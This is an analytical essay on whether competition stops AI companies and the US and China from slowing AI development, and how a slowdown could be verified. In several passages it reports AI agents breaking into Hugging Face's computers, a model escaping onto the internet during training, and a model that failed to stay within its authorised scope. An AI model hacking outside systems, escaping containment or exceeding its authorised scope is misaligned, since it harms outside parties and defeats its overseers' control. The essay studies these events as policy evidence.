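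A restraint on AI might also have to work better than most of these did. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of stations, so a country that cancels half of its planned stations avoids about half the risk. Korzekwa argues that if one AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. This is a strong argument against relying on norms to prevent the most dangerous systems altogether. It is a weaker argument against trying to delay them, since keeping every developer from building such a system for a few years would be useful even if one eventually did.

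## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

If rivalry leaves AI developers no room to hold back, their record should show that they take less care when a rival pulls ahead, respond quickly to one another's releases even with products they consider unready, and never make a serious sacrifice to slow down alone. A pause of a week or two would hardly count against the argument, because a developer can stop that briefly without losing its place. It would count much more if a company gave up part of its lead, or a product it could have sold, while its rivals carried on.

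### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had already built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't opened it to the general public. In December, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. The New York Times reported the same month that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described Google's plans to show more than twenty AI products that year, and a "green lane" to speed up their ethics reviews.

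Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard opened to users on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested it had called it a "pathological liar" and that another had asked managers not to launch it.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a company doing what the argument predicts. Google already had the technology but thought it wasn't ready, then changed its mind within weeks of OpenAI launching ChatGPT. Its earlier caution wasn't only about safety, because a chatbot also threatened its search advertising. Once ChatGPT threatened that business anyway, Google no longer had that reason to wait.

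### The pause letter of March 2023

The day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who had just incorporated an AI company, xAI. The signers wanted a pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. The companies didn't agree, and no government imposed a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on its plans, but he didn't commit to one.

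The letter proves that competition defeats restraint, as critics of the industry often claim, only if the companies would have liked to stop together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei had an interest in holding this view, since his company kept training models. But if other company heads shared it, they were in a deadlock, meaning that they all preferred continuing to a joint pause, and better monitoring or more trust would not have led them to stop.

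### Promises that depend on rivals

From 2023, the leading developers published policies on the safeguards they would need before training or releasing more capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since 2024.

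Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This applies Aschenbrenner's reasoning about countries to a company. Anthropic had promised to restrain itself even at a competitive disadvantage, and it withdrew that promise for the reason given in the argument from incentives.

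A company can make a conditional promise in good faith, since matching one's rival is the sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But a company following that strategy would also offer to do more when its rivals were careful, and these provisions applied only when rivals were careless.

### The pauses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic lost some sales, but a company that restricts a release can still use the model itself and train the next one. In September Musk likewise thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Fudenberg and Koh found that such a gap between building and releasing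 models can also make it harder for rivals to keep to a shared slowdown.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI companies then began to hold back some of their training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed intrusions by its own models, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI model got onto the internet during training, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

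That second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after testing whether teams of agents could escape its research environments and fixing the weaknesses it found. It also barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced all this only on 23 October. A rival that had slowed down in response and relied on public statements would have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused.

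| What the company held back | How long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview** | From April 2026 | Selected organisations used it |
| **OpenAI: some training of its latest models** | Two weeks, announced 18 August | It prepared GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September |
| **Anthropic: some riskier training** | Several weeks, announced 31 August | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
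| **OpenAI: training of its most capable models** | 11 days, to 1 October | It held its developer conference, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| **OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October** | Shelved, as reported on 28 September | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| **Anthropic: first stage of training its next model** | At least six weeks, from November to January | It had released two new models in November |

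OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and neither seems to have hurt it much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the second pause, but had presumably trained it well before then. A company with no competitors would also stop to fix a research environment that its models could escape from, so these pauses are weak evidence about whether competition prevents restraint. They do count against the extreme claim that no developer dares to stop for even a day.

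OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company had meant to sell the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers might have disliked that too, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, though Google and Anthropic did not have to compete with Astra in the autumn.

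### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left Anthropic before his share options vested. Four days after Coxon's accusation, Amodei published his essay, whose title borrows a phrase from the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

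Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, comparable to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
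3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which requires it to spend money and give up some secrecy but not to slow down. Amodei expected to slow down together with others, and wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His essay therefore fits the argument from incentives better than its title suggests, because he accepts that a developer loses commercially by holding back alone. He disputes the argument's next claim, that rivals cannot bind one another.

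Altman said the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. This is true of dangers to the buyer but less true of dangers to outsiders such as Hugging Face, because those dangers are an externality.

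*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains Amodei's "race to the top" theory of how one company can improve the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise about evaluators is a good example of rivals matching each other's care instead of speed. But a practice spreads this way only if the staff or customers it attracts outweigh its disadvantages to the company, and a long delay probably wouldn't attract enough of them.

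### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown and then sponsored a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that checks whether the company fixes the problems found.

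The one-page document creates no federal requirement that anyone can enforce, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that it also sets no penalties. None of its terms limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could meet them all and train its next model as fast as before.

The signers met officials on 3 December to settle some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company breaks them, unlike those on the original page.

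### What became of the evaluators

Within a week of the essay, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it.

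The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had agreed. Yet a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before already decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

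On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This largely keeps the September promise, though only METR's reports will show how much its staff can see.

OpenAI took longer and promised less. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.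 He also notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

Competition explains some of this retreat, because an evaluator with enough access to verify that a company is limiting how fast it develops AI can also see information that would be valuable to its rivals.

### Anthropic's delay

The restraint that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 fits the argument least well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic had no agreement that its rivals would do the same. Anthropic also paused general releases of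 new frontier models and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, except for safety work.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would erase nearly half its lead. But in his September essay he had hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

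Anthropic also chose to stop releasing models at a time when a pause would hurt its business fairly little. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). A pause in releases hurts a company more as its products age.

Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's delay did not contribute to these gains, because the delayed model would have come out later. In early December it was still unclear whether rivals would benefit from the delay, or whether Anthropic would start training in January as planned.

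The waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition constrains Anthropic. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic waits 14 days on its own. He says Anthropic's wait may grow, so the gap may partly reflect caution about a new rule. But it is also what one would expect from a company that would accept a long delay only if its rivals shared it.

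Amodei still calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the only obstacles to a pause are a lack of trust and verification. If he wouldn't, no inspection system could lead to a pause, though it might still help slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

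### Why the companies held back

Amodei's own explanation is fear, and the order of events supports it for OpenAI, whose training pauses followed particular incidents. The second pause ended once the company had repaired the faults it found. Fear also explains why the companies acted in 2026 rather than in 2023, when they faced the same competition but nothing comparable had gone wrong. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise traces the change to the Hugging Face attack, evidence of misuse and accumulating warnings, though he still thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

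Fear of lawsuits probably played some part. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might make a claim. American regulators have also opened an investigation of the industry. These risks give a company good reason to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, but they don't explain as well why Anthropic delayed a model that had harmed nobody. Amodei also argues that a company that obeys the new rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. If liability were his main worry, he might have asked Congress for protection in return for regulation.

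Some critics suspected that talk of slowing down was marketing ahead of a share listing. Alberto mentions this reading of Amodei's first essay in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though he takes Amodei at his word. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that companies sometimes act out of prudence when they are unsure of the financial markets before a listing. The evidence is mixed. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, so talk of slowing down was not a sure way to please investors. Anthropic announced its delay only after listing its shares in November, when it had no offering left to promote. Still, a reputation for caution may be worth money to a company whose customers worry about what its products might do.

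The most serious charge is that the leading companies want a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and said their interest in an antitrust exemption was a pretext for forming a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules Amodei proposes. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, because subscribers would get less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

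Two firms in a patent race can both profit from agreeing to go slowly, even when nobody is in danger. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that AI company heads who favour a joint slowdown may be motivated partly by profit, and their support for one doesn't prove that they are afraid.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, answers that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe, and that such agreements eventually increase output and competition. Bergmayer thinks the companies chose their words badly. They could have agreed to develop safety procedures together and let slower releases follow. Even such an agreement has legal limits. European regulators fined car makers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Altman said that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption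 or legislation" to begin, Tom's Hardware reported.

The companies' later conduct does not look much like that of a cartel. They went on releasing competing models through the autumn, and Anthropic delayed its next one with no sign that its rivals would do the same. Amodei also asks for limits set by law, which would apply to companies that never agreed to them. Whether those limits would protect the leaders depends on how Congress wrote them. A costly audit for every developer would burden newcomers most, whereas a waiting period for only the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up.

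## Whether the United States and China are in the same race

American developers could agree to slow down, or Congress could make them. The usual objection is that China would keep going even if America stopped. This assumes that China is trying to build the same thing as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would continue regardless of what they did. Either assumption could be false. A country that wants AI in every factory and clinic is competing with the United States, but it might not mind much if an American company reached AGI first, provided it could buy or copy the result.

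### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Most of its measures concern faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation, wider use of AI in government and exports of American chips and models to allies. These measures would help an American company reach AGI, but the case for them does not depend on AGI being possible.

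Others in Washington have aimed at AGI directly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes both the commission and President Trump, who said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

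American policy on chips has been less consistent than these statements. The Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer. In December it said it would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, the administration's willingness to sell China better chips for a share of the revenue suggests it was not convinced that a lead of a few months would decide which country dominates the century.

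The Commerce Department tightened the policy again on 16 November 2026 by restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations had been renting computing power. Four days later Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips", but added that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a divided cabinet, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish.

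### What Beijing wants

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI used. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with AI spreading through industry, science, health care and public administration. China could meet those targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

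Chinese leaders have also mentioned AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to both its development and its risks. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot, so the statement is weak evidence of a race.

The Chinese companies state their goals more plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has told interviewers his goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and that the eventual aim was superintelligence. In February 2025, Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend more than $90 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone. The gap suggests that Alibaba was not investing at the pace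 of American companies, though it might have done so with more money and unlimited access to chips.

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared the technology to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In November 2026, President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

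The Chinese government's public response to the American debate of September 2026 was mainly about who should make the rules. Asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted to continue them but saw the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He was much sharper about American chip controls, calling them "economic coercion" in November remarks repeated in Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Beijing could easily see an American proposal that everyone slow down as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

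### Is China racing to AGI?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues similarly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans who describe a race to AGI have offered little evidence that the Chinese state has joined it. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) helps explain why it might not have. Ding studied earlier industrial revolutions and found that the countries that gained most from technologies such as electricity were those that spread them widely through the economy, which were not always those that pioneered them. China's AI Plus plan is consistent with that lesson.

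William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University disagree. Their paper *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes state-backed institutes in Wuhan that pursue AGI through brain-inspired research and through robots and simulated environments in which a system learns by acting. They think Americans who watch only large language models could miss this work. The paper is good evidence that the state pays for AGI research, but not that it is running a crash programme, because governments fund many lines of research without expecting any of them to win a war.

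A crash programme would probably have visible effects. The government would direct scarce chips to one or two developers, stop them publishing, and keep their best researchers at home. News outlets reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, which fits this description. But Chinese companies have continued to release powerful open-weight models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A state that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would not normally allow such releases unless it were behind, since a follower gains customers and goodwill by sharing and has no lead to protect. Open releases would be stronger evidence against a crash programme if they continued after a Chinese company had taken the lead.

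On present evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government supports them but has not made AGI the overriding national goal. That could change quickly, and Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly a prediction that it will.

### Two countries with different prizes

In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs. To see how different payoffs change the result, suppose that the United States values finishing first at 100 and second at 40, while China cares mostly about using AI and values them at 100 and 95. As before, a country that accelerates alone has a two-in-three chance of finishing first, and both lose 5 if either accelerates. The American payoff is listed first.

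| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The US keeps to the baseline** | 70, 97.5 | 55, 93.3 |
| **The US accelerates** | 75, 91.7 | 65, 92.5 |

In this example, China would not keep racing if the United States stopped, because China does better at the baseline as long as the United States stays there too. The United States accelerates because that is its dominant strategy, and China then gains slightly (0.8) by following. If following had a downside for China greater than 0.8, China would stay at the baseline.

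American policy can also change China's payoffs. China values second place at 95 only if it expects to be able to use what the winner builds. If it starts expecting to be cut off from the best chips and models, second place might be worth 40 to it as well. Accelerating alone would then add 10 to its payoff and subtract 5, so it would race even if America held back.

But chip controls also make it harder for China to win. If a chip shortage meant that accelerating raised China's chance of finishing first by only two percentage points, the gain would be 1.2, and China would again stay at the baseline. So the controls increase China's motive to race but reduce its ability to. Which effect is larger depends partly on how fast China can replace American chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI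 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he also said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply.

### How belief in a race can create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. Even if nobody was racing when the talk began, it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make officials less willing to discuss shared problems with the other side.

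In the stag hunt, a small loss of confidence may be enough to start a race. Suppose a side is 50% confident that its rival is holding back, slightly more than the 44% it needed in the earlier example to hold back itself. If a year of speeches about dominance lowered that confidence to 40%, it would start to race, even though nothing in the rival's laboratories had changed. The rival would then have real evidence that the other side was racing.

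The "missile gap" is the best-known precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Nikita Khrushchev added to the rhetoric by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, and the true number was probably lower. The United States was already ahead, but the Kennedy administration still planned a force that grew to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union later built up its own force until it had more missiles than the United States.

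Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American companies first presented AI as a benefit to all humanity and later as a contest with China, partly because fear of China is about the only thing that wins support from both American parties. China's leaders hear these arguments too. If they believe that whoever comes second will be permanently subordinate, they can try to catch up or to stop the leader, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Werner notes that after the United States imposed export controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and set up a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Unlike some critics of the race, she agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage, and she would think alarm justified if China were fully committed and Washington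 were lagging.

Two other works argue that racing would be a mistake even if the prize were enormous. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence is worth racing for only if it would give its owner overwhelming power. They warn that losing control of such a powerful technology would be very dangerous, that a frightened rival would be tempted to attack before the technology was finished, and that it could threaten democracy in the winning country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. According to Abraham and colleagues, both pairs recommend international arrangements modelled on Cold War arms control that would let inspectors examine the newest models during development.

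An obvious reply is that race rhetoric is a symptom, and that the rivalry and the capabilities behind it would remain if Americans stopped talking about a race. The United States and China were rivals over Taiwan and trade before anyone worried about AGI, and China's 2017 plan came five years before ChatGPT. Bessent says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

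This reply is convincing about rivalry in general, because the two countries would compete over chips, weapons and markets whatever anyone said. It is less convincing about a race to AGI, which requires one side to believe that the other is close to a decisive and permanent victory. Neither can directly observe how close the other is, so what each side says about its intentions matters more. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, for example, worked because American analysts couldn't count them.

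### The dialogue of 2026

The United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The former officials he cites favoured the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations at the first session, which took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

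Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it.

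Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, the way OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

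By November the aims had grown a little. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"). The Centrum.cz article adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new understanding mainly extends an old one.

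Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of the guardrails, but the statement was a change from September. The next formal session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI, just as the White House Accord does not limit how fast the companies do. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even so, the talks count against the strongest version of the argument from incentives, in which rivals this close have nothing to discuss. Both governments evidently see some dangers they would rather avoid together, and a channel that works in a crisis would give each some evidence of whether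 the other tells the truth.

### What it would take to verify a slowdown

An agreement to slow down would require each side to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing. Chips are the natural thing to count, because only a few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run uses a great many at once. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort the possible methods by how much cooperation they need:

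- A country can use satellites, customs records, energy data and informants without the other's permission.
- Inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and developers only if the host lets them in.
- Chips could report their own location or activity, if both sides trusted the hardware.

A training run of 10²⁷ operations lasting 100 days would need about 290,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023 that can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a small city. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from anyone with satellite images and energy data. Thirty sites with 10,000 chips each would look like ordinary data centres, though connecting them would slow the training.

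Hiding a training run also gets easier as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this continued for three years, the same result would take about 13,000 chips and 18 megawatts. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall steadily to keep the same systems out of reach, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

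Finding the chips is also easier than establishing what they are used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would separately declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the declared work to check that the records matched. They could do this on a secure computer so that the developer didn't have to hand over its model. The method would need tamper-resistant chips and a fairly complete register of who owned them, and a country could still try to use unregistered chips.

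The United States and China have few ways to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Nvidia has developed software that can report roughly where its chips are, but the United States is interested in it as a way to stop smuggling, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a back door. China is unlikely to trust a tool introduced to enforce American export controls as a neutral monitor. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance even with their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

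Outside evaluators at American companies can provide part of the verification an agreement would need. METR's staff, for example, could confirm that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace. China would have to trust METR and let comparable evaluators into DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each government would also have to convince the other that it had no secret military project, which no company's evaluator could do. A pause on the largest training runs would be much easier to verify than a general limit on the speed of research, because inspectors could check much of it by counting chips and monitoring power supplies, whereas research can advance through small experiments and better ideas that can't be detected from outside the building.

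## What can and cannot be forecast from incentives

The last step of the argument from incentives is that if AI development continues and no agreement to slow down is ever reached, people can foresee where it will lead. For that to be true, incentives have to produce effort, the effort has to produce technical results, and people have to use the results. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure of the whole chain.

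### The nuclear states that never were

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the original four since then. South Africa also built a few bombs, but dismantled them around 1990.

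Kennedy had some basis for his fear. A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told him that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade (Yusuf 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*). McNamara named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so within the decade. In 1975 the CIA listed ten further countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives, but only Pakistan and South Africa did.

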